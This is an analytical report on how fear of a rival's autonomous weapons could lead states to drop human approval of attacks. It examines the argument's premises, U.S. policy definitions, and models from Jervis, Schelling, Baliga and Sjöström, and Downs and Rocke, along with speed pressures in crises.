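# Reciprocal escalation risk: how fear of an adversary's autonomous weapons could make a state more reckless with its own

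## The argument and its terms

Reciprocal escalation risk, as it applies to autonomous weapons, is the danger that a state loosens control over its own weapons because it believes a rival has already done so, or because it is losing a war to a rival that has. A state may do this without wanting machines to choose whom to kill. It may have kept a person in charge of every attack for years, and may still think that is better even as it abandons the practice.

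Suppose two armies fight over a river crossing, each with armed drones that can recognise vehicles. In the first army, an operator must check the image and approve every strike, while the second army's drones strike as soon as the software finds a match. When jamming cuts the radio links, the first army's drones circle and wait while the enemy's keep attacking, and within a week the first army is losing. It could set its drones to strike without approval in an afternoon. But nobody has tested them in that mode or knows how often they would mistake an ambulance or a friendly truck for a target. The commanders have to decide whether to make the change anyway.

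### Where the argument comes from

In August 2016, Frank Kendall, then the Pentagon's chief weapons buyer, told an Army audience about an Israeli experiment he had watched, according to Breaking Defense's *Should US Unleash War Robots?* (2016). A tank detected incoming fire, turned its turret and aimed its gun, then waited for a person to pull the trigger. Kendall said it would take "nothing" to automate that last step. He said that others would do it, and that the United States would be at a fundamental disadvantage if it did not.

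Versions of the idea were already in circulation. *The International-Relations Argument Against Killer Robots*, published in Defense One in August 2015 by a drafter of the Future of Life Institute's open letter against AI weapons, argued that states' fear of falling behind one another would start an arms race and push them to hand more decisions to machines. Robert Work, the deputy defense secretary, came closer to the present argument in March 2016. He promised that the United States would not delegate lethal authority to a machine, but said in the same answer that it might face a competitor "more willing to delegate authority to machines than we are" and would then have to decide how to compete. Sauer (2016), in *Stopping ‘Killer Robots’*, took this as a reason for a treaty, since unilateral restraint might not last. Scharre's briefing slides, *Ground Robotics*, called the choice the "Terminator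 Dilemma": autonomous weapons seem a bad idea on legal, ethical and safety grounds, but an enemy may not care, and a military's job is to win.

None of these officials announced a plan to give up human control. A Pentagon spokesman insisted that Kendall had proposed no change of policy, and in 2017 Work still said that the United States would not design weapons that decide what target to hit (Breaking Defense, 2017). The idea has since entered official doctrine. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg story of June 2026, quotes a revised American targeting manual as saying that the speed of war and adversaries' progress in AI "may require" completely autonomous systems. Asked about it, a Pentagon official replied that a human is always in the loop for critical decisions.

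Most of these sources are American, but Scharre's slides include Valery Gerasimov, the chief of Russia's General Staff, asking how to fight "a robotized enemy". This is much the same fear from the Russian side, though he was asking which robots to build rather than which rules to drop.

### Weapons, control and recklessness

The usual definition of an autonomous weapon comes from the U.S. Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), the directive that governs such weapons in the American forces. It defines one as a system that, "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". To engage a target is to attack it. Human Rights Watch (2023) noted that the 2012 version had said "human operator", but the change matters little because the glossary describes an operator as a person. A weapon that can attack without being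 told to is autonomous even if someone watches it and can stop it. A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has chosen. A specific group means something like "that column of tanks" rather than "any tank of that model". Kendall's tank was semi-autonomous only because it waited for an operator's decision before attacking.

The wording may change. In a June 2026 memorandum, the White House told the Pentagon to review and update the directive within 90 days, according to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*.

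Human control here means that a person decides on each attack, or on each specific group of targets, with enough information and time to refuse. Specialists call this having a human "in the loop"; a human "on the loop" only supervises and can intervene. American law requires neither. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* explains that the Defense Department's directive does not ban autonomous weapons and never uses the phrase "in the loop". Horowitz (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, complains that Pentagon officials and foreign leaders keep citing an in-the-loop requirement that does not exist. The directive does require "appropriate levels of human judgment", but Sauer points out that somebody might one day judge the appropriate level to be none. Operators can also gradually lose control without any change in the rules if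 they approve the machine's suggestions faster than they can examine them.

A restraint is a limit on weapons or their use that a state keeps although it could break it, whether the limit comes from a treaty, a policy or habit. A state that lacks autonomous weapons because it cannot build them is not showing restraint. Anduril's Altius drone better illustrates the term. Just Security reports that the drone can carry out a whole mission alone but that, according to the company's chief in 2023, an operator still makes the final decision to attack. Delegation means handing a decision to use force from a human to a machine, or from a leader to subordinates in advance.

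Delegation need not be reckless. Scharre counts at least 30 countries with defensive systems that can fire by themselves under human supervision, mostly to protect ships and bases from attacks too fast for a person to respond to, and few people call this use reckless. A state uses autonomous weapons recklessly when it takes less care than it would accept if it were not afraid. Nobody can observe what a state would accept without that fear, so the practical test is to compare its conduct with its own earlier conduct or its peacetime rules along six dimensions, most of which correspond to limits in the American directive.

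| Dimension | More careful | More reckless |
|---|---|---|
| Supervision | A person approves each attack or can stop it in time | Nobody watches, or nobody could intervene in time |
| Testing | Realistic trials against an enemy who adapts | First real trial is in combat |
| Target set | Specific objects, such as incoming missiles | Broad classes, including people |
| Area | A small zone where commanders know who is present | A large or populated zone |
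| Running time | Minutes, with a fixed end | Hours or days of searching |
| Retaliation | A person decides whether to answer fire | The weapon answers by itself |

### The five premises

Written out, the argument runs as follows.

1. The rival is less restrained, or the state believes that it is.
2. Restraint costs military effectiveness.
3. A state that fears defeat values survival above the restraint.
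4. The state can drop the restraint quickly.
5. The result is more dangerous for both sides.

Premise 1 concerns what leaders believe about their rivals as much as what those rivals actually do. Work suggested, in remarks carried by NZ Herald, that authoritarian regimes may like weapons that act alone because they keep the power to act among a handful of leaders, though this is conjecture about motive. Sacks (2023), in *A Framework for Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems Deterrence*, saw hesitation about fielding fully autonomous weapons in both Beijing and Washington. But proof that a rival holds back would not defeat the premise if frightened leaders never learned of it. Evidence that leaders generally believe in their rivals' restraint, or have some means of checking it, would count against the premise. Checking looks hard because, as Sauer observes, full autonomy may come down to a software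 switch, and an inspector cannot easily tell how a drone was set the day before.

Kendall defended premise 2 by arguing that a force that worries less about killing civilians decides faster. A weapon that needs no radio link is also harder to jam. Work thought that people working with machines would beat machines alone, at least for a while, and Kendall conceded that Work might be right. Sauer gives another reason for militaries to keep people in the chain, which is that weapons could kill their own side at machine speed. The premise would be doubtful if forces that kept human approval fought as well as those that abandoned it, or if armies tried autonomy and went back. Here too a false belief could start a state down the path, though the belief would be harder to sustain in a war, where results come in every day.

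Army leaders contradicted premise 3 after Kendall's speech. Patrick Murphy, the Army undersecretary, told reporters that the Army would not compromise on protecting civilians, whatever its competitors did. This is weak evidence, because the Army gave up nothing by making that promise in 2016. A state that was losing a war and never used a forbidden weapon that would have helped would be much stronger evidence, but one would still need to know why it held back. If it feared worse retaliation or doubted that the weapon worked, it was following its interest and had not put restraint above survival.

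Kendall's tank and the Altius are evidence for premise 4. Approval can also be quick, because in cases of urgent military need the directive lets the deputy secretary of defense waive the senior review normally required for new autonomous weapons. The waiver does not cover the separate testing rules or the standard of human judgment. Evidence against the premise would be delays that outlast the emergency, for example while engineers gather data on enemy vehicles or crews learn a new way of working. Making the switch may take an afternoon, but learning to use the weapons competently may take a year. A state that waits that long is less likely to be reckless, so the speed in premise 4 is connected to the danger in premise 5.

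Premise 5 has the most direct evidence against it. The Forge, an Australian military publication, describes research by Erik Lin-Greenberg, who used war games and surveys to compare reactions to losing a drone and losing a crewed aircraft. The loss of a drone drew milder retaliation, so a crisis may become less intense if the losses are machines. But the finding doesn't cover how people react when a drone kills someone without an order. Sacks objects on different grounds, arguing that in a hypothetical naval blockade, the most stable arrangement is one in which autonomous weapons reliably attack any ship that crosses a line, and the approaching fleet knows it. That seems right if the weapons are predictable and the warning is clear, but a state that has just skipped testing its weapons cannot count on them to be predictable. Evidence that hastily released weapons made fewer errors than people,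 or that rivals responded to them with caution, would damage the premise more.

The first four premises explain why a state would give up human control, but only the fifth makes doing so a risk to both sides. The fifth must actually be true, whereas the state only has to believe the first two.

### Peace, crisis and a losing war

Kendall and Work were speaking in peacetime about a war that might never come, whereas the army at the river crossing is already losing one. Writers on the subject often fail to distinguish these situations from each other or from a crisis in which war looks imminent, though leaders in each know different things and have different amounts of time.

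In peacetime, states have to guess at a rival's weapons programmes, but they have years to respond. Their fear affects weapon designs, shortens trials and loosens doctrine. One state's precautions may alarm the other into matching them, a pattern scholars call a security dilemma. Neither state is forced to be reckless at this stage, because both have time to test their weapons.

A crisis takes that time away. The opposing forces are on alert, and each government worries that the other will strike first. Crisis stability is the absence of a reason to strike first or to release forces early. Automatic weapons may weaken it, because a government might switch on automatic return fire on the grounds that a person would respond too slowly to an attack, when in fact nobody was planning one. The main harm would be a war that neither side chose. Sacks adds that a state could openly switch its weapons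 to autonomous mode as a threat, to show that it no longer controls the decision to respond. That state would be delegating in a crisis without believing that its rival had delegated first, so this case would not by itself support premise 1.

Leaders who are losing a war can count their losses instead of guessing at them. They no longer fear starting a war, though they still fear widening it. A leader who expects to lose his office or his life if defeated may also take a gamble that would be unwise for his country. So we can infer little about what an army will do when its front is collapsing from a peacetime purchase of autonomous weapons, or about a tense but peaceful border from the behaviour of a desperate army.

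### Escalation, arms racing and reprisal

The Forge follows the strategists Thomas Schelling and Richard Smoke in treating escalation as the crossing of a limit that both sides recognise, however large or small the act. If Kendall's tank is on a ceasefire line and a commander orders it to shell the far side, knowing how the enemy will take it, the escalation is deliberate. If he switches on automatic return fire as a precaution and the enemy reads this as preparation for an attack, the escalation is inadvertent, because he meant to switch it on but did not expect the enemy to see that as escalation. If the software mistakes a hunter's shot for incoming fire and kills a border guard, the escalation is accidental. A state normally drops a restraint deliberately, but the escalation that follows can be of any kind, and the other side may be unable to tell which. In 1988 the crew of the American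 cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner that they had mistaken for a fighter, killing 290 people. Iran's leaders treated it as an attack, although Washington called it an accident.

Building more weapons is different from dropping a restraint on their use. On 30 September 2026 Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, ordered preparations for an Autonomous Warfare Command. National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* describes the order as dealing with investment, purchasing and organisation. An army could carry out all of it and still have a person approve every attack. The Defense One article of 2015 was mostly about competition to build more weapons, which may be dangerous in itself but does not show that fear makes a state careless.

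Dropping a restraint is also different from a lawful reprisal. In the law of war, a reprisal is an ordinarily illegal act that a state commits in response to an enemy's violation, to make the enemy obey the law again. It must be proportionate, it must stop when the enemy complies, and it may not be directed at certain people, including prisoners of war. The army at the river crossing wants to stop losing, and would have little reason to restore human approval merely because the enemy had done so. It may not be breaking any law either, since Scharre finds nothing in the laws of war that requires a human rather than a machine to make the decision. Governments often describe their wartime actions as responses to the other side, so the word "reprisal" in an official statement is poor evidence that an act was one. Whether the state went back to the rule once the enemy did is better evidence.

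## Models of mutual fear and of the losing side

Decades before anyone worried about autonomous weapons, theorists worked out how fear could push a cautious state into danger. Their models were about arms purchases and surprise attacks, so they need some adapting before they apply to human control of weapons. Adapting them makes it easier to see which parts of the argument depend on fear of a rival.

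### The security dilemma

The political scientist John Herz coined the term "security dilemma" in a 1950 article, "Idealist Internationalism and the Security Dilemma". He traced the problem to the lack of any government above states to protect them. Each state therefore gathers power for its own safety, which alarms the others, even if none of them wants a war.

*Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978) uses Rousseau's stag hunt to explain the problem. Hunters can catch a stag if all of them stay at their posts, and each would rather eat stag than rabbit. But if one runs after a rabbit, the others get nothing. A hunter who doubts his companions will therefore chase a rabbit himself. He may do so even if he is sure that they all want the stag, because one of them might act on impulse or distrust someone else in the group.

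In Jervis's view, the strength of this pressure depends mostly on what a state would suffer if it cooperated and the other side did not. A state that can survive being cheated can wait to see what its rival does instead of reacting to the first ambiguous sign of a threat. This complicates premise 4, that a state can drop its restraint quickly. An army that could release its drones from human control in an afternoon would have less reason to do so in advance, since it could keep people in charge until the enemy stopped doing so. Waiting becomes dangerous if the first hours might decide the war, or if the army would not notice that its enemy had switched, because software settings are hard to see from outside.

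Jervis then asked when one state's safety comes at another's expense, and identified two variables. The first is whether offence or defence has the advantage. Offence has it when destroying the other army and taking its territory is easier than defending one's own. The second is whether weapons and policies meant for defence look different from those meant for attack. Together, the two variables give four possible worlds.

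| | Offence has the advantage | Defence has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| **Offensive and defensive weapons look alike** | Doubly dangerous: arms races are likely and each side has a reason to strike first | The dilemma exists, but states can often find ways to be safe together |
| **They can be told apart** | No dilemma, but aggression is possible and states must watch for warning signs | Doubly stable |

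Europe before 1914 came closest to the top left. Most decision makers believed that whoever moved first would gain an enormous advantage, so their armies rushed to attack. They were wrong, because trenches and machine guns favoured the defender. At sea, where everyone knew that mines and submarines made an attack on the enemy's ports hopeless, each navy prepared to defend itself. The same governments feared each other on land and at sea, but the fear was much more dangerous on land, where they believed weapons favoured the attacker.

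Autonomous weapons are hard to place in the table. A ship's gun that fires by itself at incoming missiles threatens nobody who stays away, and rivals can see what it is for. A drone that hunts vehicles by itself can hold a bridge or clear the way for an invasion, and looks the same in either role. It is still unclear whether such drones will favour attackers. Human approval is also neither offensive nor defensive, so Jervis's variables are more useful for predicting how alarmed a rival will be by the weapons than for predicting whether a state will stop supervising them.

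Jervis acknowledged the limits of his theory. He blamed much of the trouble before 1914 on Germany's ill-chosen policy, and conceded that the theory cannot easily explain how the same powers had avoided war in a series of earlier crises. The dilemma makes conflict more likely between states that want peace, but an observer cannot use it to determine whether a particular rival wants peace.

### Fear of the other side's fear

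The hunters worry about what their companions will do. Twenty years before Jervis, the American economist Thomas Schelling asked what happens when each side also worries about the other side's worries. *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack* (Schelling, 1958) examines whether such worries could lead two rational players into war. The paper became a chapter of his book *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). In the later edition (Schelling, 1980), the chapter opens with a householder who goes downstairs at night with a gun and meets a burglar who also has one. Both would prefer that the burglar leave quietly. But the burglar may think that the householder is about to shoot, or that the householder thinks the burglar is about to shoot, and so on without end.

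Two sides' fears of attack need not feed on each other until somebody fires, as Schelling showed with a simple model. He supposed that peace is worth 1 to each side, a successful surprise attack 0.5, being surprised −0.5, and a simultaneous attack 0. He then gave each side a known chance of attacking for no good reason, whether through madness, misjudgement or accident. If that chance is 20% on both sides, holding back is worth 0.64 to each and attacking only 0.4, so neither attacks deliberately. The 20% risk leaves both worse off, but it does not grow. A side has a reason to attack first only if the other's chance of attacking for no good reason exceeds 50%. Both then attack, because each can follow the other's reasoning.

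In this version, fear has no effect on the decision until it reaches a threshold, and beyond that it alone determines the decision. If human control works the same way, two states might keep it through years of moderate suspicion and then abandon it together after a small change in the news. A long record of restraint would be weak evidence of how far they were from that threshold.

Schelling did find a gradual build-up when he added warning systems that make mistakes. A more sensitive system misses fewer real attacks but produces more false alarms, and in the model a false alarm launches an attack. Each side chooses its setting based on how likely it is to be attacked, which depends partly on the other side's false alarms. When one side makes its system more sensitive, the other therefore tends to do the same. This process may stabilize or keep escalating. Even if it stabilizes, both sides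 face a higher risk than if they had agreed on less sensitive settings.

This second version describes automatic return fire well. Suppose Kendall's tank and an enemy tank face each other across a ceasefire line, and each army has to decide how sure its software must be that a flash was gunfire. If one army lowers its standard from 99% certainty to 90%, its tank will answer real shots more reliably but will also fire more often when no one has fired at it. The other army then faces more incoming shells, which gives it a reason to lower its own standard.

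Both armies would benefit from agreeing on less sensitive settings, but Schelling saw that neither could easily check the other's, because a setting is partly a rule for a future emergency and there may be no equipment to inspect. He suggested that each side could instead visibly weaken its own ability to attack by surprise, or even pay to make the other side's warning system more accurate. He compared this to two distrustful business partners who each keep a padlock on a shared vault. If one cannot afford a padlock, the other should buy it for him so that they can do business. Forces that could survive a first blow would also help, because their owners would have less need to react quickly to a possible false alarm. A third armed party makes agreement harder, since two states that would accept less sensitive systems against each other may still want sensitive ones against the third.

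Schelling takes the initial chance of an irrational attack as given, so his model cannot be used to estimate whether it is 2% or 60% in a real crisis. In his model, a false alarm also leads to a full surprise attack. A stray shell from a tank is a much smaller event, and the other side may decide not to respond.

### A delegation game

We can model the choice about human control the same way, using invented numbers. Each of two states either keeps human approval for attacks (K) or delegates the decision to attack (D), without knowing what the other has chosen.

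| This state's payoff | Rival keeps approval | Rival delegates |
|---|---|---|
| **This state keeps approval (K)** | 4 | 0 |
| **This state delegates (D)** | 3 | 2 |

Each state does best when both keep human approval. Delegating alone brings a military advantage but is worth only 3, because the state dislikes handing the decision to a machine. If both delegate, neither has the advantage and the danger remains. A state does worst when it keeps human approval and its adversary delegates, because it is then the slower side.

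Let p be the chance that the rival delegates. Keeping approval is then worth 4(1 − p) on average, and delegating is worth 3(1 − p) + 2p, or 3 − p. Keeping approval is better when p is below 1/3, because 4 − 4p is then more than 3 − p. A state that would otherwise keep people in charge indefinitely will therefore delegate if it thinks there is a 40% chance that its rival has done so, even though it thinks its rival probably has not.

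Now suppose that being the slow side is a catastrophe, worth −4 instead of 0. Keeping approval is then worth 4 − 8p, which beats delegating only when p is below 1/7, or about 14%. The state is more vulnerable, so it needs more confidence that its rival will also keep approval, even though its opinion of machines and its intelligence about the rival haven't changed. This is Jervis's point about how much a state loses by being exploited, and it suggests that small or exposed states will find restraint harder than large ones.

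If the only change to the first table is that delegating alone is worth 5, delegating becomes the better choice whatever the rival does. It yields 5 rather than 4 if the rival keeps approval, and 2 rather than 0 if the rival delegates. This is a prisoner's dilemma. Both states still prefer mutual approval, worth 4, to mutual delegation, worth 2, but if they play only once, neither has any reason to refrain from delegating. Reassurance doesn't help, because a state that became certain of its rival's restraint would take advantage of it by delegating.

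The argument in this report needs the first kind of game, the stag hunt, in which each state really does prefer to keep approval if its rival will. In a prisoner's dilemma the state would have delegated anyway, and fear of the rival is at most an excuse. So it is not enough for premise 2 that restraint costs something. It must cost a lot when the rival has delegated, and less than the state cares about human control when the rival has not. (Repetition blurs the line. If the states expect to face each other indefinitely, Jervis thought that even a prisoner's dilemma could be treated much like a stag hunt, since each would give up the chance to cheat if the other did too.)

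The argument can also fail in the other direction. If soldiers who approve each strike fight nearly as well as machines, being the only side to keep approval might be worth 3 instead of 0. Keeping approval is then better than delegating whatever the rival does, and a frightened state that understood this would keep it. Such a state would also keep approval if mutual delegation were so dangerous that it was worth less than being the slow side.

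If mutual delegation is the worst outcome for both states but each would still like to be the only one to delegate, game theorists call the situation chicken. A state that expects its rival to delegate will back down, so each tries to convince the other that it has already committed to delegating. This fits the threat Sacks described, in which a government openly puts its weapons in autonomous mode. The danger is that both governments do this at the same time, each expecting the other to back down.

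Leaders sometimes reason in nearly this way, though without drawing up a table. Jervis found a British army memorandum of 1903 about whether to build a railway near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. It covered the cases in which only Britain built, only Russia built, and both built, and it recommended building. It omitted the case in which neither built, which might have saved both countries the money. An official who leaves out the top left cell of the table will recommend delegation at any value of p.

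The thresholds apply to peacetime and crises, because in a war p may no longer be a guess. Once the army at the river crossing has watched the enemy's drones attack through jamming for a week, it can treat p as 1, and its choice is between 0 and 2. Promises about what the enemy would prefer no longer help it.

### How a few aggressive leaders could frighten everyone

Baliga and Sjöström (2004) showed in *Arms Races and Negotiations* why two states that both prefer restraint might still not hold back, even when each is almost certain that the other is peaceful.

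Two governments decide at the same moment whether to build a new weapon. Building has a cost c, which varies between leaders and is known only to the leader who bears it. This cost can be moral or political as well as financial, so it can also represent a leader's reluctance to delegate. A leader who goes without the weapon while the rival has it loses d, which is larger than any leader's c. A leader who is the only one to have it gains a small amount, μ. Leaders whose cost is below μ will build whatever the rival does. All others would prefer that neither side build.

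A leader builds if the cost c is less than the expected benefit, (1 − p)μ + pd, where p is the chance that the rival builds, μ is the benefit of building if the rival does not, and d is the benefit if it does. In an invented example with delegation in place of building, costs are spread evenly between 0 and 10, d is 12 and μ is 0.1. Only the 1% of leaders with costs below 0.1 would delegate even if they were sure the rival would not. But a leader who knows that this 1% will delegate has an expected benefit of about 0.22, so the 2.2% of leaders with costs below 0.22 will delegate too. Against a 2.2% chance, the benefit rises to 0.36, which raises the share to 3.6%. The next steps give 5.3%, 7.3% and 9.7%. By the seventeenth step every leader delegates, including those with the highest costs. These are steps in a chain of reasoning and need not take any time.

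The chain reaches every leader if the costs meet what Baliga and Sjöström call the multiplier condition. If F(c) is the share of leaders whose cost is c or less, the condition is that F(c) × d is at least c for every possible c. This means that however reluctant a leader is, there are enough less reluctant leaders to make holding back too risky. An arms race is then certain for any μ above zero, however small.

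The condition can easily fail. Suppose that most leaders are very reluctant to delegate and few are almost willing, so that F(c) is (c/10)². To keep the aggressive share at 1%, let μ be 1. By the same reasoning, the share that delegates now rises from 1% to 1.2% to 1.3% and stops. Mutual delegation is still possible if everyone expects it, but nothing forces the states into it. So the existence of a few ruthless governments matters less than whether many others are only slightly less ruthless, and many more are slightly less ruthless than those. Nobody has measured this for autonomous weapons, and it is hard to see how anyone could.

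Talk can help leaders avoid arming, even when lying carries no penalty. Suppose each leader can announce that he is a dove or a hawk before deciding whether to arm. Every leader wants the other side to hold back, which gives him a reason to claim to be a dove. Baliga and Sjöström found an arrangement in which the announcements still carry information, because leaders in the middle care most about doing the same as their rival. These fairly tough leaders announce that they are hawks. The peaceful majority announce that they are doves, and so do the most aggressive, who want to be left alone while they arm. If both leaders say hawk, each recognises the other as tough but not truly aggressive, and neither arms. If one says hawk and the other says dove, both arm. If both say dove, the peaceful leaders hold back and accept a small risk that the other side is lying.

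If truly aggressive leaders are rare enough, this reduces the chance of an arms race from certainty to almost nothing. But both the most peaceful and the most aggressive leaders use conciliatory language, so on its own it is weak evidence of their intentions. Baliga and Sjöström class Hitler as an insincere dove because he signed the 1935 naval agreement, which limited the German fleet to 35% of the British one, without intending to respect it. They class Ronald Reagan as a hawk. He called the Soviet Union an evil empire and later concluded successful arms control agreements with it.

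Their result depends on several assumptions that governments do not meet. The model treats each country as a single person who chooses once, and it assumes both sides know the distribution of costs. The authors point out that real countries contain extremists who may not want talks to reduce tension. Talks also reduce only uncertainty about motives. If the problem is a warning system that makes mistakes, as in Schelling's second version, a sincere conversation between two peaceful leaders will not fix it, and the two tanks at the ceasefire line would still shell each other by accident.

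### Whether restraint reassures or invites attack

The argument so far assumes that a rival's restraint makes a state feel safer. Strategists in the deterrence tradition believe that some rivals attack when they see weakness, so they would tell a state to match or exceed its rival's autonomous weapons and to say so loudly. Baliga and Sjöström admit that their model cannot settle this dispute, because they assume that mistrust is the problem. Jervis gave the deterrence side its best-known example. Britain's leaders in the 1930s had concluded that needless suspicion helped cause the First World War, so they treated Hitler as a man with limited grievances. Their policy might have worked well if Germany had been acting out of fear.

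In *The Strategy and Technology of Conflict*, a later model of bargaining, Baliga and Sjöström (2019) derived the conditions under which each view is right. If conflict would do little damage and moving first brings a large advantage, toughness on one side encourages toughness on the other. Otherwise toughness makes the other side more cautious, and softness makes it bolder. The argument about reciprocal escalation depends on the first case. It looks weaker between nuclear powers, for whom conflict would be extremely destructive, and stronger in a fast local fight over a strait or a border post. This is a loose application of the model, since its players decide whether to challenge each other and not how to supervise their weapons, but it suggests that fear of a rival's autonomous weapons need not have the same effect everywhere.

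Andrew Kydd, an American political scientist, tried to account for both views. In a 1997 article he supposed that some states are greedy and want war while others want only security, and that a state's early arms choices can reveal which kind it is. In his model, security seekers have no reason to arm if greedy states are rare enough. Fear does not spread in a chain as it does in Baliga and Sjöström's model, because Kydd includes only two kinds of state, with none in between to pass the fear on.

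In later work Kydd concentrated on costly reassurance, a gesture that a peaceful state is willing to make and an aggressive one is not. In the delegation game, a reluctant state's payoff rises by 2, from 2 to 4, if it can move both sides from mutual delegation to mutual approval. An aggressive state, which gets 5 from delegating alone, gains 3 by fooling its rival into holding back. A convincing gesture must therefore reduce the reluctant state's payoff by less than 2 and the aggressive state's by more than 3. A speech about human control would not qualify, because it reduces neither payoff. Pulling drone units so far from the border that they could not join a surprise attack might qualify, because an aggressor would lose much more by it than a defender.

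Such gestures may be rare. In *Breaking out of the Security Dilemma*, Montgomery (2006) argues that states can show peaceful motives without endangering themselves only when defensive weapons look different from offensive ones and neither attack nor defence has the advantage. If defence has the advantage, all states will buy defensive weapons, so buying them reveals nothing and a state must make a large concession to be believed. He illustrates this with the naval race between Britain and Germany, Khrushchev's troop cuts and Gorbachev's arms control policies. A promise to keep a person in the loop looks like a poor gesture by this standard, since a greedy state would make it too.

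### A leader who is losing

In 1994 the political scientists George Downs and David Rocke published a model of what they called gambling for resurrection. In the model, a leader runs a war on behalf of citizens who can remove him if it goes badly. If he expects them to remove him after any defeat, he has nothing to lose from a worse defeat, so he may continue or widen a war that they would be better off ending.

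Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a losing leader can either continue cautiously or release unsupervised, little-tested weapons. A disaster here means an outcome worse than losing, such as the weapons massacring refugees and drawing a powerful neighbour into the war.

| | Victory | Ordinary defeat | Disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Caution** | 10% | 90% | 0% |
| **Release** | 25% | 45% | 30% |

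If victory is worth 100 to the state, ordinary defeat 0 and disaster −100, caution has an average value of 10 and release has an average value of −5, so the state should be cautious. But a leader who will lose power after any defeat cares only about the chance of victory, which release raises from 10% to 25%.

Release can be the better choice even for a leader who might survive an ordinary defeat. Let s be his chance of surviving one, and assume that he always falls after a disaster. Caution keeps him in office with probability 0.10 + 0.90s, and release with probability 0.25 + 0.45s, so release is better for him when s is below 1/3. A leader with an even chance of surviving an ordinary defeat would be cautious out of pure self-interest. A leader certain to fall after any defeat would also be cautious if he thought that a disaster would mean prison or execution and dreaded that at least half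 as much as he wanted to win. The model assumes that the leader sees all defeats as alike and that his generals will carry out the order.

A state can also have good reason to gamble. If ordinary defeat already means conquest or massacre, a disaster may be little worse. With the numbers above, release is better for the state whenever disaster is less than 50 points worse than defeat. The leader and the citizens then agree, and the decision is desperate but not selfish. Premise 3 covers both cases, because it concerns a state that puts survival first, but they call for different remedies. An offer of exile might persuade a doomed leader to stop, while a population that expects to be killed needs a guarantee of its own safety.

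Losing leaders might also take risks for psychological reasons. In prospect theory, which Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky introduced in 1979, people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, and each further loss hurts a little less than the one before. In one of their experiments, 92% of people preferred an 80% chance of losing 4,000 to a certain loss of 3,000, although the gamble loses more on average. When the same amounts were gains, 80% took the certain 3,000.

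Suppose a leader is safe in office, cares only about his country, and counts anything short of victory as a loss, with defeat a loss of 100 and disaster a loss of 200. If his pain grows only with the square root of the loss, defeat hurts by 10 and disaster by about 14. Caution then brings an average pain of 9.0 and release about 8.7, so he releases the weapons. But the result depends on how quickly the pain levels off. In 1992 Tversky and Kahneman estimated a much straighter curve, which raises losses to the power 0.88. With that curve, caution hurts by about 52 and release by about 58, so the leader stays cautious. Prospect theory therefore implies that gambling is more likely in a losing war, but not that it is certain.

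It is also hard to know what a leader counts as a loss. A leader who has accepted that a province is gone may see a ceasefire as a gain and become careful, while another with the same army and territory may still want the province back and take more risks to regain it. The experiments involved individuals choosing between sums of money, and a war cabinet may choose differently.

Neither model of the losing side requires the enemy to have autonomous weapons. A leader losing to well-aimed artillery has the same reasons to gamble as one losing to unsupervised drones. If a desperate government abandons human control, that alone does not show that its enemy's choices about control influenced the decision. One would want to know whether the enemy had delegated first, whether delegation was why it was winning, and whether the losing side believed so when it decided.

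## Speed, hidden settings and unreliability

Little in those models is specific to autonomous weapons. The delegation game applies equally to any weapon a state would rather not use, and desperate leaders gambled long before drones existed. Autonomous weapons may add to ordinary mutual fear because they react faster than people, outsiders cannot see whether a person controls them, and they sometimes do things their owners did not expect. But their unreliability may also lead a state to keep people in charge.

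### The pressure to react faster

Altmann and Sauer (2017), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability*, traced the pressure for speed to the radio link between a drone and its operator. A remotely controlled drone sends images to the operator and must wait for instructions. The signals may take a few seconds, and the operator may take a few minutes to decide. A drone that can act without instructions has an advantage, and where waiting would mean losing the drone, an army will be tempted to leave the decision to software.

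Their main example is a political crisis in which two hostile swarms (groups of drones that coordinate their movements) are close together. The software on each side has a split second to react to signs of an attack, and drones that hold their fire may be destroyed before they can shoot. If the software mistakes a glint of sunlight for a rocket flame, it may start shooting.

This pressure is stronger when an attack destroys weapons quickly. Suppose an army has 100 drones and an enemy attack destroys six every second. Software that returns fire after two seconds still has 88 drones to use, but an operator who needs 15 seconds has only 10. The army could order its operators to decide within five seconds, which would leave 70, but few people can make sense of a confusing situation in that time. Their approval would become a formality even while it was still required. If the attack destroyed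 only one drone a second, the slower operator would still have 85, and the army could wait for a decision.

How much an army loses by waiting in this example depends on how fast the enemy's weapons destroy things, whether a person or a machine decided to launch them. An enemy planning a surprise attack has time for officers to approve each target beforehand. So an army may automate its return fire because it fears such an attack, even if it is sure that its rival keeps people in charge. It would then be delegating without holding premise 1, the belief that the rival is less restrained. The rival's own delegation matters more once the fighting has begun, when two swarms are manoeuvring against each other and the side that consults an operator before each move falls behind.

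Paul Scharre, who led the team that wrote the Pentagon's first policy on autonomous weapons, has this second situation in mind when he warns of an arms race in speed. He told 80,000 Hours that militaries might have to go faster to keep up, even if they are not comfortable with it. He thinks it may take several decades for war to become too fast for people to keep up with. He also points out that warships have had automatic air-defence modes since at least the 1980s and that navies have seldom used them in conflict. This is some evidence that a force can own fast weapons without coming to rely on them, though few fleets in that time have faced many missiles at once.

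Speed may also make leaders more careful. In remarks reported in NTI's *Risky Business*, the political scientist Michael Horowitz said that fighting at machine speed could bring a country a quicker victory or a quicker defeat. His 2019 article "When Speed Kills" had already treated speed as a main source of danger. According to GovAI's *Michael C. Horowitz on When Speed Kills*, it examined how autonomous weapons could affect arms races, deterrence and escalation by speeding up operations and reducing human control over battlefield choices. A leader who believes he could lose a war quickly has a reason to put his weapons on automatic, but he also has a reason to settle the dispute before fighting starts. The prospect of quick defeat should therefore make governments slower to enter a crisis but hastier once they think war is unavoidable.

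The effect of automation also depends on which delay it removes. Horowitz, Scharre and Alexander Velez-Green argued in *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (2019) that the need to fight at machine speed could increase unintended escalation, but that automation, properly used, could give leaders more time in a crisis. If software recognises a missile launch a minute sooner, a president has another minute to think. An army short of time could therefore buy better sensors and keep its human operators.

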